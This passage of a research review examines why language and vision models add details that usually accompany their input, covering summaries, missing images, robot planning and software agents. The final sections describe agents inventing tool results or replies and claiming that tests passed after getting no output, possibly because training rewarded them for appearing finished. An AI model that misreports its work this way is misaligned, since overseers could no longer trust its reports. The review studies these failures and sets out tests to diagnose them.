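In "A famous singer in North Korea is", only "singer" distinguishes the question, and the other six words would also fit a question about the leader, so L is (6 + 1)/1 = 7. Replacing "singer" with a three-word phrase such as "singer and songwriter" would lower L to (6 + 3)/3 = 3.

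Zhang and colleagues measure the errors with a relative error rate, R. This is how often the model gives the common answer to the rarer question, divided by how often it gives that answer to the common question, where it is correct. If the two rates are 45% and 90%, R is 0.5.

They trained models from scratch on sequences of randomly chosen tokens, which let them set P anywhere from 2 to 100 and L from 1 to 100. R rose in a straight line with the logarithm of each:

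R(P) = α log(P/P₀) and R(L) = β log(L/L₀),

where α, β, P₀ and L₀ are constants fitted to the results. Every doubling of P therefore adds the same amount to R. If R is 0.2 at a popularity ratio of 5 and 0.3 at a ratio of 10, the law predicts 0.4 at a ratio of 20. It can't hold at the extremes, since it gives negative error rates when P is below P₀ and has no upper limit. Within the tested range, though, it worked well outside the artificial setting. The researchers fine-tuned existing models on invented facts in ordinary language, and the law predicted their error rates with an average relative error of 8%.

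### The effect of model size

In a third version of the law, R also rises with the logarithm of model size. Zhang and colleagues, who tested models with 160 million to 13 billion parameters, suggest that larger models compress what they learn more efficiently and so merge rare facts into common ones.

The training runs were very different from how developers train real models. The paper's main text gives the amount of training data as 19.6 million tokens, while a table gives 1.96 million. Even with the larger figure, the 13-billion-parameter model had about 660 parameters for every token, whereas Olmo-7B trained on roughly 3 trillion tokens, or about 430 tokens for every parameter. Developers also usually train larger models on more text, which contains more mentions of rare facts, and an experiment that holds the text fixed leaves out this benefit. The models above 2.8 billion parameters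 came from several families, so they differed in design as well as size. The paper's theoretical argument covers the effects of popularity and length but doesn't address size.

Examples from commercial models show that size doesn't prevent the problem. When the prompt put a dead cat in Schrödinger's box, GPT-4o correctly put the cat's chance of being alive at zero. When a longer prompt also listed the usual contents of the box, it answered 50%, as in the textbook version. A Qwen model wrongly named Yoshua Bengio as a famous African researcher in machine learning. But these are single examples, and none compares a large model with a small one. The effects of popularity and length are well supported, at least in models of up to 13 billion parameters. The claim that larger models overshadow more hasn't been proven for models trained in the ordinary way.

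### Amplifying the neglected word

The same researchers propose a fix, CoDa, that requires no training. It hides the words of a question one at a time to find one that the model is neglecting. It then compares the probability of each possible next token with and without that word:

score(y) = log p(y | full question) − log p(y | question with the word hidden).

Suppose that "Kim" has a probability of 0.50 with "singer" in the question and 0.60 without it, while the name of a real singer has 0.10 and 0.01. "Kim" scores log(0.50/0.60) = −0.18, and the singer scores log(0.10/0.01) = 2.3, so CoDa chooses the singer. To avoid picking absurd words, it considers only tokens with at least 1% of the top token's probability. (This is a form of contrastive decoding, which compares a model's scores with and without the evidence.)

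The researchers tested CoDa on Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. When the models were asked for a proverb with an unusual ending, such as "Actions speak louder than thoughts", accuracy rose from 28.8% to 41.9% for Llama and from 31.3% to 42.5% for Mistral. On questions whose accompanying passage conflicts with what the model learned in training, accuracy rose from 8.5% to 26.8% for Llama and from 12.6% to 27.7% for Mistral. These gains suggest that the neglected word often did affect the model's probabilities, but not enough to change the answer. Even with CoDa, both models got nearly three quarters of the questions about conflicting passages wrong.

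### Knowing that words go together

A model can also give a right answer only because the words often appear together. Zhang, Li and Wu (2024), in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, tried to distinguish this from knowing a fact. They invented countries, cities and facts that no model could have seen before, for example that Copperton is the capital of Andoria and is famous for its lion. They then fine-tuned models on one of two kinds of text. The plain text stated each fact in ten ways. The indirect text never put the question and the answer in one statement. For a real country, it might say that London is red, Paris is green and Rome is blue, and that the capital of France is green. France then appears equally often with all three cities, and only the colours identify its capital.

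The researchers compared the probability of "Copperton" after "The capital city of Andoria is" and after "The capital city of Andoria is not". A model that knows the fact should give very different probabilities. After training on the plain text, the models strongly preferred Copperton to other cities, so they had learned that the names go together, but adding "not" barely changed Copperton's probability.

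The table shows how LLaMA 3 8B then did on questions about the invented facts.

| Question | After plain text | After indirect text |
|---|---|---|
| Which animal is Copperton famous for? | 100% | 100% |
| The same question as multiple choice | 58.2% | 98.8% |
| Which city is famous for its lion? | 52.5% | 97.5% |
| Which of two cities' famous animals runs faster? | 65.0% | 84.0% |
| Which animal is Andoria's capital famous for? | 38.8% | 92.5% |

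Judging by the simple question alone, both versions of the model would have seemed to know the facts. Size made little difference, since a 70-billion-parameter model also reached only 35.0% on the last question after training on the plain text. When the researchers undid the fine-tuning layer by layer, they found that the plain-text model's answers to simple questions depended on its middle layers, while its answers to questions that needed reasoning depended on the lowest third. The model may therefore store the two kinds of knowledge in different parts, at least for newly learned facts.

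The experiment may exaggerate the difference. The indirect text lists several candidates and identifies the right one, which is good practice for multiple-choice questions. Ten phrasings are also very few compared with the many ways real training data mentions that Paris is the capital of France. Models have probably learned more than co-occurrence for well-known facts, but a right answer to a simple question about a rarer fact is poor evidence that the model would answer differently if the facts were different.

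### Names and nationalities in summaries

A summariser has less need to rely on associations, because the source is in its input. *When Do Pre-Training Biases Propagate to Downstream Tasks?* (Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) showed that systems of the time still relied on them. One article described Jung Lee as a well-known French writer born in Paris. BART, a language model fine-tuned to summarise news, called Lee "one of South Korea's best-known writers".

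To measure such errors, the researchers took the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia biographies of more than 9,000 people and replaced each person's name with that of someone from another country, leaving the rest unchanged. When they replaced the name of the French sprinter Antoine Richard with Naoki Tsukahara, BART wrote that Tsukahara "was born in Tokyo, Japan to a Japanese father and French mother", none of which was in the article. The researchers counted an error whenever a summary gave the nationality associated with the new name instead of the one in the article. They used 400 altered articles for every pair of countries.

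| Origin of the new name | BART | PEGASUS |
|---|---|---|
| Americas | 2.8% | 0.6% |
| Europe | 13.1% | 1.4% |
| Asia | 27.1% | 4.6% |
| Africa | 3.7% | 1.6% |

This is cleaner evidence than any of the image experiments provide. A summariser has almost no reason to mention Japan when given Antoine Richard's biography, so nearly all the errors must come from the new name. Guessing that someone called Naoki is Japanese would be reasonable if the article didn't give a nationality, but it said that the athlete was from France. Memorised biographies don't explain the pattern either, because the error rates for names from outside Wikipedia were still 26% for Chinese names and 32% for Vietnamese ones, compared with 4% for German and 2% for French.

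PEGASUS made fewer errors mainly because it copied more. When a model copies a phrase such as "a former athlete from France" from the article, it has little opportunity to guess a detail. PEGASUS's summaries copied an average of 8.5 consecutive tokens at a time, compared with 2.0 for BART.

Ladhak and colleagues also asked the underlying models, before any training on summaries, to fill in the country in "[Name] is a citizen of ...". BART chose the right country for 71% of Asian names but only 14% of American ones. Across countries, this accuracy correlated at about 0.8 with the error rate in summaries, for both BART and PEGASUS. The associations therefore probably came from the original training, though names that clearly belong to one country would also be easier to learn during fine-tuning. Fine-tuning mattered more in a study of two classification tasks. Steed, Panda and colleagues found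 in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* that reducing a model's stereotypes before fine-tuning did little to reduce discrimination in these tasks, and that the fine-tuning data explained the differences better.

The fine-tuning method affected how many errors BART made in summaries, but not which nationalities those errors most often involved. Updating only a small set of added parameters cut the overall error rate from 12.9% to 6.7%. Updating only the last layer cut it to 4.6%, although that version also copied more. Asian names still produced the most errors with both methods.

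Gupta, Varimalla and colleagues (2025), in *AdvSumm*, tried to weaken these associations in training. BART first converts an article into vectors and then writes a summary from them. During training, their method shifts the vectors slightly in the direction that makes the correct summary least likely:

e′ = e + ε × sign(∂Loss/∂e),

where e is the original set of vectors and ε sets the size of the shift. The model then has to produce the correct summary from the altered vectors e′, which should stop it from relying too heavily on any small part of the input, such as a name.

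This cut BART's nationality errors from 5.6% to 1.8% overall, and from 13.4% to 4.4% for Asian names. The starting rate is lower than in the earlier experiment because the researchers did their own fine-tuning. ROUGE-1, which measures how many words a summary shares with a human-written one, fell from 43.5 to 40.0. Part of the improvement may come from summaries saying less and leaving out nationality. Flan-T5, a 2022 model, made such errors in only 0.8% of summaries before the new training and 0.7% after. The severe errors of 2023 were therefore not typical of all models available then, and BART's rates are not a guide to current systems.

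### True details that the source doesn't contain

Some additions to a summary are true. Bao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *FaithBench*, had 11 annotators mark unsupported content in 660 summaries, which ten models had written of 66 passages. They used three classes:

- *Benign* content isn't in the passage, but world knowledge, common sense or logic supports it, and a reader would find it acceptable or welcome.
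- *Unwanted* content either contradicts the passage or is neither in it, inferable from it nor true.
- *Questionable* content is unclear, and people may disagree about whether it is unsupported at all.

The classes can overlap. In one of the paper's examples, a passage states that water has a smell, but the summary calls it odourless. The summary contradicts its source but agrees with world knowledge.

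The results depend on what is counted. The table shows the share of summaries with at least one problem for five of the ten models. Bao and colleagues chose passages on which automatic detectors disagreed, so the rates are far higher than for ordinary summaries.

| Model | Unwanted | Unwanted or questionable | Any of the three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39.3% | 52.5% | 65.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 47.5% | 55.7% | 67.2% |
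| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49.2% | 62.3% | 83.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 52.5% | 59.0% | 65.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.1% | 70.5% | 80.3% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet did slightly better than Gemini 1.5 Flash on unwanted content, but much worse when benign additions were also counted. The larger Llama model did better than the smaller one on every measure. If overshadowing grew with model size and caused most of these errors, we would expect the larger model to do worse.

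True facts added to a summary can help some readers and mislead others. A reader of a news summary may be glad to learn that a town is in Belgium even if the article doesn't mention it. Bao and colleagues point out that users often value such help, which is a good reason not to treat benign additions as errors. But if a summary of a witness's statement correctly adds that his car was insured, a lawyer may believe that the witness said so.

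We can't use world knowledge to judge whether a private fact added to a summary is benign. Piya and Beheshti (2026) say in *AgenticSum* that summaries of medical notes can include diagnoses, treatments and patient characteristics that the notes don't support. They cite earlier research that attributes such additions to patterns learned in training, especially where the notes are ambiguous. Suppose nine in ten patients with a certain diagnosis take the usual drug. A summariser that always adds the drug will be right about those nine, but the tenth patient's doctor may have avoided it because of an allergy.

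True details that the source doesn't contain should therefore count as faithfulness errors whenever a summary presents them as coming from the source. They are usually less harmful than false ones, but a model that adds whatever usually accompanies the topic will produce both, so counting only the false ones underestimates how often it adds details by association.

### How often current summaries contain unsupported details

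Human annotation is too slow to keep up with new models. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, therefore built FaithJudge, which gives a language model other summaries of the same article, with annotators' marks and explanations, and has it judge a new summary. With OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge, FaithJudge caught 81% of the summaries with unwanted content and wrongly flagged 13% of the faithful ones. Its accuracy averaged 84% across the two groups, compared with at most 69% for methods that had no annotated examples. It handled benign additions poorly, flagging 34 of 84 summaries in that class.

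FaithJudge found unsupported content in 7.6% of responses from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 15.9% from GPT-4o and 28.4% from Llama-3.1-8B. These totals combine four tasks with very different rates. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, they were 25% on FaithBench's difficult articles, 9% on other summaries, 4% on descriptions of businesses from structured data, and under 1% on questions about supplied passages. The judge's own mistakes also matter. If it errs as often on Gemini's summaries as on the annotated ones, the true rate on the FaithBench articles would be about

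(25% − 13%) / (81% − 13%) = 18%.

A later list, in *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025), has Gemini 2.5 Flash at 6.3% and GPT-4.1 at 11.9%.

The same model's rate of unsupported content can vary widely between tests. According to a copy of an older leaderboard on Ecosyste.ms (2025), 0.7% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's summaries and 0.8% of o3-mini's contained unsupported content. FaithJudge's figures for the two models were 10.2% and 12.5%, around 15 times as high. The older leaderboard used mostly short articles and a small automatic detector, while FaithJudge used articles on which earlier models had made mistakes.

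In late 2025, Vectara, the company behind the older leaderboard, replaced it with a harder test of more than 7,700 documents, including legal, medical and technical texts of up to 32,000 tokens. The prompt limits models to the passage and forbids inference and outside knowledge, so even a benign addition breaks the instructions. The small Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest hallucination rate, at 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro, then newly released, had a rate of 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 were all above 10%.

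One possible reason the more capable models did worse is that models trained to reason draw more inferences, including sensible ones, despite the instructions. Another is that the detector makes more mistakes on their wording. An earlier version of Vectara's detector was right only about 56% of the time on FaithBench's difficult summaries (averaged over faithful and unfaithful ones), where guessing would score 50%. Leading models of 2025 added something unsupported to roughly one in ten summaries of demanding documents, and did so much less often with short, simple documents. These rates are only a rough guide, because developers have released newer models since then.

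### Errors that only resemble association

None of these rates measures how many of the unsupported details came from association. Sun and colleagues fit almost every known kind of wrong answer into their theory, including those caused by outdated training data, random sampling and facts that appear only once in training. If "association" means any learned link between input and output, their account is close to true by definition. As with images, a more useful test is whether a detail would disappear if we replaced the thing it usually accompanies.

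The nationality errors pass this test because the researchers changed only the name. The answer "Elton John" also passes, because it became less likely without the sentence about the film. Overshadowing is also well established in the artificial training runs, where the researchers set the frequencies themselves. It is only a plausible explanation for the answers of commercial models, whose training data is secret.

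Other errors only resemble those caused by learned associations. Some of FaithBench's passages combine information about two unrelated people in the same profession to make models confuse them. If a summary credits one footballer with the other's goals, the detail is typical of a footballer, but the goals came from the passage. The model has misread who scored them, and clearer wording in the passage would correct the error.

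Training can also teach a model to add details without determining which ones. BART was fine-tuned on XSum, a set of BBC articles and summaries known to be noisy. When Ladhak and colleagues fine-tuned it on two cleaner news collections instead, nationality errors became less common but still followed the associations from the original training, with correlations of 0.91 and 0.94. The noisy examples seem to have made BART more likely to add a nationality, with its learned associations determining which one.

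Vectara found more unsupported content for longer and more complex texts, perhaps because models lose track of what the source says and fill in what is typical. An experiment could separate these two causes using contracts that models summarise wrongly, for example by giving the usual notice period of 30 days when the contract specifies 45. One version would move the clause to the top of the document. Another would leave it in place but present the same terms as an invented type of agreement with no usual notice period. If only the first change corrected the summary, the model had failed to find the clause. If only the second did, association had outweighed a clause that the model had found. If either change alone corrected it, the error needed both causes.

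## What do models and agents report when the expected thing is missing?

Sometimes a model never receives the evidence it needs, because an upload fails, someone forgets an attachment or a program loses a file between two steps. It then has only the request and what it has learned to expect when people make such requests, whereas a summariser that gets a contract's notice period wrong has the contract itself.

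### Questions about pictures that nobody sent

For *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions about pictures, such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?", and sent them to leading models without any picture. The questions cover 20 categories, including medical scans, birds, circuit diagrams and handwriting. GPT-5 checked each answer for any mention of the missing picture or sign of uncertainty. An answer with neither counted as a "mirage".

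The strongest models of late 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described the absent picture more than 60% of the time on average. When the researchers added the kind of instruction evaluators often use, telling the model to base its statements on the visual evidence, most models confidently described the absent picture 90% to 100% of the time. This instruction normally comes with a picture, so it probably acted as another cue that a picture was present.

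The models flagged missing pictures more often in their public chat apps than through the programming interfaces that developers use. But when the researchers added the line "Number of attachments: 1", the apps did about as badly as the interfaces. This result is weaker evidence of association, because the line is false and a model might simply treat it as true.

The models often invented very specific details. Gemini 3 Pro reported a Texas number plate reading "BYR 3342" and a crowd of exactly 98 people. When the researchers asked which celestial object the image showed, Gemini 3 Pro described Mars, GPT-4.1 described Saturn and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described the Moon. Each is a typical answer to that question, so agreement between the models would not have been evidence that the answer was based on an image.

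### A lean towards disease

Asadi and colleagues also asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe five kinds of medical image and give a final diagnosis, 200 times for each kind, again without providing an image. "Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most common single answers, but diseases together outnumbered both. The frequent ones included melanoma, carcinoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment.

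Most moles are harmless, so these answers don't reflect how common disease is in the population. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) suggests that they reflect how common it is in training data, because people tend to collect and publish medical images that show something noteworthy. If so, a model can reproduce its training data accurately and still badly misrepresent the world.

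The experiment used one model. The prompt claimed that an image was attached and asked for a diagnosis, and that request may itself suggest illness. When asked a more open question about a chest X-ray, GPT-5 invented a normal one, with clear lungs and a normal-sized heart.

### Right answers without the picture

Many invented descriptions lead to right answers. Asadi and colleagues tested four leading models on six benchmarks with and without the images. Without images, the models kept an average of 70% to 80% of the accuracy they had with them. The share ranged from 60% to 99% across benchmarks and was highest on medical ones.

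This ratio makes the images look less useful than they are, because random guessing also earns points. On MMMU-Pro, a test of academic questions with four options each, GPT-5.1 answered 47.9% correctly without images and 76.0% with them, so it kept 63% of its accuracy. Random guessing would score 25%, and the share of its above-chance accuracy that it kept is

(47.9 − 25) / (76.0 − 25) = 45%.

The paper's counts of right answers also imply that Gemini 3 Pro kept only 47% to 55% of its accuracy on three of the benchmarks without the images. On two of those, the images more than doubled its accuracy, although Asadi and colleagues state that this didn't happen for any model on any benchmark.

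Still, the questions clearly contain many clues to the answers. The researchers trained a small text-only model on 100,000 questions from a chest X-ray benchmark, with the images removed. On new questions from the same benchmark, it beat both the leading vision models and the average radiologist. Because it had practised on the benchmark's style of question, the result is better evidence about the benchmark than about radiologists.

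Asadi and colleagues then removed every question that any of three models had answered correctly without images. After that, GPT-5.1's accuracy with images on a microscopy benchmark fell from 61.5% to 15.4%. Random guessing among five options would score 20%. GPT-5.1 may have scored below chance because it often gave the same wrong answer with the image as without it. The remaining questions are probably also harder than average.

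The researchers also told GPT-5.1 that the image had been removed and asked for its best guess. Accuracy fell on all three benchmarks they tried. The model did better without this notice in 23 of MMMU-Pro's 30 subjects, worse in five and equally well in two. If it had only been choosing the most probable answer given the text, the notice should have made no difference. Asadi and colleagues infer that models have two modes, and that a model behaving as though it sees an image uses cues it doesn't use when told to guess.

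That is possible, since describing a typical image could bring to mind details that usually go with the right answer. But a model may also reason less carefully when asked to guess. The comparison also covers only one model and one wording. A third prompt would help separate these explanations. It could state that the image is missing and ask the model, before it answers, to describe the image that would normally accompany the question. If accuracy recovered, the description helped.

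### Whether a mirage is a kind of hallucination

Asadi and colleagues distinguish mirages from hallucinations. In their terms, a hallucination adds an ungrounded detail within a valid frame, such as a fork in a real photograph of broccoli, while a mirage makes up the frame itself by assuming there is a photograph when none was provided. They point out that a mirage can be correct in every detail.

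The distinction is useful in practice because a simple program can check whether a message has an attachment but not whether a photograph contains a fork. It doesn't show that the two errors have different causes. In both, the model adds what usually accompanies the input. A caption that correctly guesses a sink outside the frame is also ungrounded but true.

Ahmed and colleagues describe a mirage in a way that fits this view. They suppose that a model without an image answers as though it were averaging over the images that usually go with the question:

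p(answer | question, no image) = Σ p(answer | question, image) × p(image | question),

where the sum runs over possible images. If most images that accompany questions about moles show melanoma, the average will lean towards melanoma. The formula is an assumption about how models fill the gap, and the researchers didn't measure whether models do this.

They also calculate how weakly ordinary training discourages a model from ignoring images. The best model that ignores them has an average penalty that is higher than the best possible one by

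I(A; V | Q) = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V),

where A is the answer, V the image, Q the question and H the uncertainty that remains. Suppose that an image always settles a yes-or-no question, but that the answer to such questions is "yes" nine times in ten. Ignoring the image then costs 0.33 on average, compared with 0.69 if the two answers were equally common. And if the training data never includes a question without a suitable image, training doesn't penalise any answer to one.

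An experiment with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, supports this second point. Before fine-tuning, the model gave unsupported answers to 44.7% of questions that came with a blank or wrong image. After fine-tuning on questions with the right images only, it gave them 96.4% of the time. When the researchers added blank images and trained the model to decline them, it declined every blank image in the test but still gave unsupported answers for 91.6% of the wrong ones. With both blank and wrong images in training, the overall rate of unsupported answers was 6.1%.

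The examples in training therefore strongly affect whether a model answers. Part of the effect may come from learning to answer briefly, because just telling the original model to answer directly raised its rate to 89.9%. Neither result shows what determines the content of the answer, where learned associations would matter most.

### Blank and mismatched pictures

Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Leap*, tested some later models by pairing each question with the right image, a wrong image from the same field, a wrong image from another field and a black image. When the image was wrong or black, Claude Opus 4.8 answered without expressing doubt 76% of the time, Kimi-K3 92% and GPT-5.4 97%. These figures are the paper's rates multiplied by 4/3, because the paper reports unsupported answers as a share of all pairs, including the quarter that had the right image.

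These figures probably greatly overestimate how often models invent what they see. The language model that judged the answers checked only for signs of uncertainty, so it would also have counted an answer that accurately described the wrong image. Ahmed and colleagues, who used a judge that read a caption of the image the model had received, found a rate of 28.1% for Qwen2.5-VL-72B on similar questions. Miah and colleagues' figure for the same model works out at 98%. Differences in the questions and prompts may account for some of this gap. Ahmed and colleagues' rate is also too high, since human annotators agreed with only about 60% of the mirages their judge found.

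In a second prompt, Miah and colleagues asked the models whether the image was related to the question, unrelated or blank. Claude Opus 4.8 now accepted 15% of the blank and wrong images as related, Kimi-K3 16% and GPT-5.4 24%. These models can therefore usually recognise a mismatch when asked about it, so poor perception can't be the main reason they answer anyway. Some of the weaker models did little better than before, and one accepted every image.

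When a model has a real image, its answer is harder to classify, because you can't tell from the wording whether the model used the image. *Mirage Probes* (2026) compares a model's responses with and without the image and tests whether the difference can be detected from its internal state.

### Tasks that need an object the room doesn't have

A language model that plans a robot's actions may receive an instruction that doesn't fit the room. Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *HEAL*, gave 12 models a household task and a written list of the objects in a simulated scene, and asked them for a set of goals such as "soap inside washing machine". Because the scene was in words, poor vision can't explain an invented object. The researchers introduced four kinds of mismatch:

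- They *added a distractor* to the task, as in "Be sure not to bump into the printer" when there was no printer.
- They *removed an object* that the task needed from the scene.
- They *renamed objects* in the scene, for example by changing "bucket" to "pail".
- They *replaced the scene* with an unrelated one that had none of the objects the task needed.

The table shows how often the goals for VirtualHome, one of two simulated environments, included the absent object or the old name of a renamed object.

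| Model | Distractor added | Object removed | Object renamed | Scene replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 60.5% | 36.6% | 27.4% | 66.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 21.0% | 46.7% | 21.8% | 60.1% |
| GPT-4o | 3.5% | 31.1% | 27.0% | 60.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.2% | 45.5% | 36.6% | 40.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.2% | 50.9% | 7.8% | 61.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.0% | 8.3% | 7.2% | 20.1% |

Not all of these are inventions in the ordinary sense. A model that sets the goal of not touching the printer is following its instructions, and one that writes "bucket" for "pail" is referring to an object that is present. The more revealing results are in the second and fourth columns, where the stronger models almost always ignored a distractor, but most of them often included a missing object when the task depended on it.

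Chakraborty and colleagues attribute some of these errors to co-occurrence. When both soap and a washing machine were missing from a laundry task, models tended to invent the washing machine but not the soap. This is weak evidence for this explanation, because the washing machine is also more important to the task. In other cases, models may have copied the instruction. One model was told to put a book on a shelf in a room that had neither, and it set exactly that as its goal.

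Comparing the two environments suggests that copying isn't the whole explanation. Tasks in BEHAVIOR, the other environment, usually name the objects to move. In VirtualHome, a task might be to write an email, and the model has to work out that it needs a computer and a keyboard. If copying were the main cause, there should be more errors in BEHAVIOR. But when the researchers replaced the scene, GPT-4o included 9.9% of the missing objects in BEHAVIOR and 60.9% in VirtualHome. If the model fills in objects that usually go with an activity, that would explain the difference, though the VirtualHome tasks are also more complicated in other ways.

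Extra reasoning didn't help Gemini 2.5 Flash. In VirtualHome scenes where objects had been replaced, it included 61.9% of the missing objects with reasoning on and 47.1% with it off. Telling models which objects they had invented helped only partly. Three small models still included 25% to 42% of the missing objects in their revised goals.

A model can also avoid inventing an object and still fail to report that the task is impossible. When one model had to turn on a washing machine in a bathroom that didn't have any, it turned on the shower. Another reported that there was no cat to pick up, then set the goal of picking up some clothes. These substitutions seem to result more from pressure to produce a plan than from false beliefs about the room. The right response in such cases was an empty plan, and Gemini 2.0 Flash was the only model that sometimes explicitly declined.

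### Questions that take an object for granted

Instructions can imply that an object exists without asking for any action. Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues (2026), in *When Prompts Override Vision*, compared the effect of such instructions with the effect of objects appearing together in photographs. To find an absent object that suited a scene, they scored how strongly each candidate was associated with every object in the photograph, using the kind of score Sun and colleagues used for phrases, and added the scores. For one photograph of a baseball game, the highest-scoring absent object was a baseball cap. The researchers asked whether the photograph contained a cap and, separately, "What logo appears on the baseball cap worn by the batter?" As a control, they asked whether it contained an unrelated object, a statue.

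The table gives the error rates for 3,000 photographs. In the last column, an error means that the model answered as if the false assumption were true.

| Model | Says an unrelated object is present | Says an associated object is present | Accepts a question that assumes the associated object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 2.1% | 13.2% | 40.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 2.8% | 18.5% | 35.2% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 5.9% | 35.1% | 58.4% |
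| Molmo-7B-D | 14.4% | 38.8% | 70.9% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 8.9% | 45.4% | 93.7% |

All five models made many more errors when the question assumed the object was there. Khayatan and colleagues conclude that an instruction's presuppositions can mislead models more than learned co-occurrence does. The comparison doesn't quite establish this, because the cap is both associated with the scene and presupposed by the question. Asking for the colour of the absent statue would have isolated the effect of the presupposition, but the researchers didn't do this. If models described the statue as readily as the cap, co-occurrence would matter little once a question assumed the object was there.

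The scoring may also account for part of the difference. A yes-or-no question prompts the model to consider whether the cap exists, but the model can only get the logo question right by correcting the user.

A model that accepts a question's presupposition is also relying on a learned pattern, but a different one from the link between bats and caps. Questions about a cap's logo usually come with an image of a cap that has one, and the usual reply describes the logo. The missing X-ray is similar, except that the question presupposes the whole image.

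### Unusual events in video

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Do LVLMs Truly Understand Video Anomalies?*, examined how vision-language models judge whether events in a video are abnormal, as surveillance systems must. They analysed which visible things appeared with which phrases in the models' training data, and ran experiments under different data settings. The models tended to rely on pairings between familiar objects and phrases describing normal or abnormal events, and made mistakes when an object appeared in a scene where its pairing didn't hold.

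A model that relies on how objects are usually described may report a threat when a cook carries a knife through a restaurant kitchen, because knives often appear in descriptions of attacks. It may also report nothing unusual when a car drives along a footpath, because cars often appear in descriptions of ordinary traffic. What counts as normal depends on the place, so an object's usual associations in text aren't enough to judge it.

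The researchers then trained models on pairs of clips that looked alike but differed in meaning. This improved detection and reasoning on six datasets, particularly where the scene determined whether an event was abnormal. We would expect this pattern if the models had relied on fixed associations. The training might also have taught them to use more of the visual detail, so the improvement alone doesn't show how much of the original error came from association.

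A separate benchmark, *FineVAU* (2026), found that five video models could recognise settings and people but missed fine details and brief events, "often hallucinating normalcy". Limited perception could explain much of this, because an event that is small and lasts a moment is easy to miss. A strong expectation would make matters worse. Suppose that one clip in 1,000 from a shop shows a theft, and that a blurred movement is 50 times as likely in a theft as in ordinary shopping. The odds of a theft are then

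1/999 × 50 = 50/999,

or a probability of about 5%. A system that reports only the more likely event will describe a customer browsing. It will be right about 95% of such clips but will miss every theft in them, which are the events that the shop installed the camera to catch.

Whether a model errs towards alarm or calm depends on the pattern it has learned. Gemini 3 Pro tended to invent disease when asked for a diagnosis, whereas video models often describe ordinary activity when something unusual happens. Correcting for a general bias in either direction would make the opposite error worse.

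### Agents that misreport their own screens

Software agents produce much of their own evidence. An agent clicks a button or runs a command, reads the result and chooses the next step. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), which is unrelated to the study of missing images, classifies an agent's action as a hallucination if it is unfaithful to the task instructions, the history of earlier steps or the current observation, such as a web page, file or tool output. Choosing the wrong page because the software is unfamiliar is an error but not a hallucination.

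In one example, an agent had to send two colleagues separate messages about their passwords. After writing to Mike Chen, it tried to open a conversation with Mark Johnson, but the screen still showed Mike's. The agent proceeded as though the switch had worked and sent Mark's password information to Mike. In another example, a colleague asked an agent which department had organised a meeting. The agent's input didn't include this information, but GPT-4o answered anyway, and another model replied that it was Engineering.

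Such failures are hard to reproduce because an agent may take a different path on each run. The researchers therefore saved everything an agent had received just before a risky decision and gave the same snapshot to each model. They used o4-mini to judge each model's reasoning and chosen action. The table shows how often three of the models clearly hallucinated.

| Situation | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
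|---|---|---|---|
| The goal is impossible | 59.3% | 45.7% | 41.2% |
| An action didn't have its expected effect | 38.5% | 20.5% | 26.9% |
| Someone asks for information the agent lacks | 32.3% | 37.1% | 32.8% |
| The instructions are unclear or misleading | 34.8% | 20.3% | 34.1% |
| Earlier steps are repetitive | 34.5% | 32.5% | 33.3% |
| Earlier steps contain errors | 31.1% | 18.5% | 32.5% |
| A pop-up interrupts the task | 0.0% | 15.0% | 2.1% |
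| All snapshots | 33.9% | 29.0% | 30.8% |

The researchers measured these failure rates at moments they chose because agents often fail there, so the rates don't show how often agents hallucinate in ordinary work. The judge also agreed with human annotators on only 76% of a sample of 160 decisions, so differences of a few points between models mean little. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

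Zhang and colleagues report that agents sometimes tried to click buttons that weren't there, or invented a colleague's reply when none had arrived. Several of the errors are what we would expect from association, because a required button is usually on the page and a new conversation usually opens after a click. The researchers suggest that training for open-ended conversation encourages models to fill such gaps, but they didn't test this by comparing models with and without that training.

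Other explanations fit as well. The agent that wrote to the wrong colleague may have failed to find the name in a long text version of the page. The high rates for impossible goals could come from a tendency to complete the task no matter what, or impossible goals may be harder to recognise than failed clicks.

### Tool results that never arrived

The same ambiguity affects reports about tools. Reasoning models sometimes say they searched the web or ran a program when they could do neither. An agent can also call a real tool, get nothing back because the call timed out, and then report a plausible result. MIRAGE-Bench includes related behaviour, but its rates combine invented buttons, invented replies and other unfaithful actions, so they don't show how often agents invent tool output.

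Suppose a coding agent runs a set of tests, gets no output and reports that all the tests passed. A learned association could cause this report if passing results usually follow such a command in the training data. Other possible causes are training that rewarded the agent for appearing to finish, and confusion with an earlier run whose results are still in the agent's input.

The best way to distinguish association from reward is to choose cases where they would lead to different reports. Researchers could use a command that normally ends in failure, such as a test of a feature that nobody has built yet, and remove its output. An agent driven by association would invent the usual failure, while one driven by reward would invent a pass to make the task look complete. Clearing earlier test results from the input would rule out confusion with a previous run.

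The researchers should also vary the reward. Promising full credit for an honest "no output arrived" might not be enough, because a model can keep a habit after the reward that produced it is removed. It would be better to compare two copies of the same model, one rewarded in training for claiming success and the other only for results that appear in the tool's log. If both copies invented failures for commands that usually fail, association would be the more likely cause. If only the first copy invented results, and they were always favourable, the cause would more likely be the reward.

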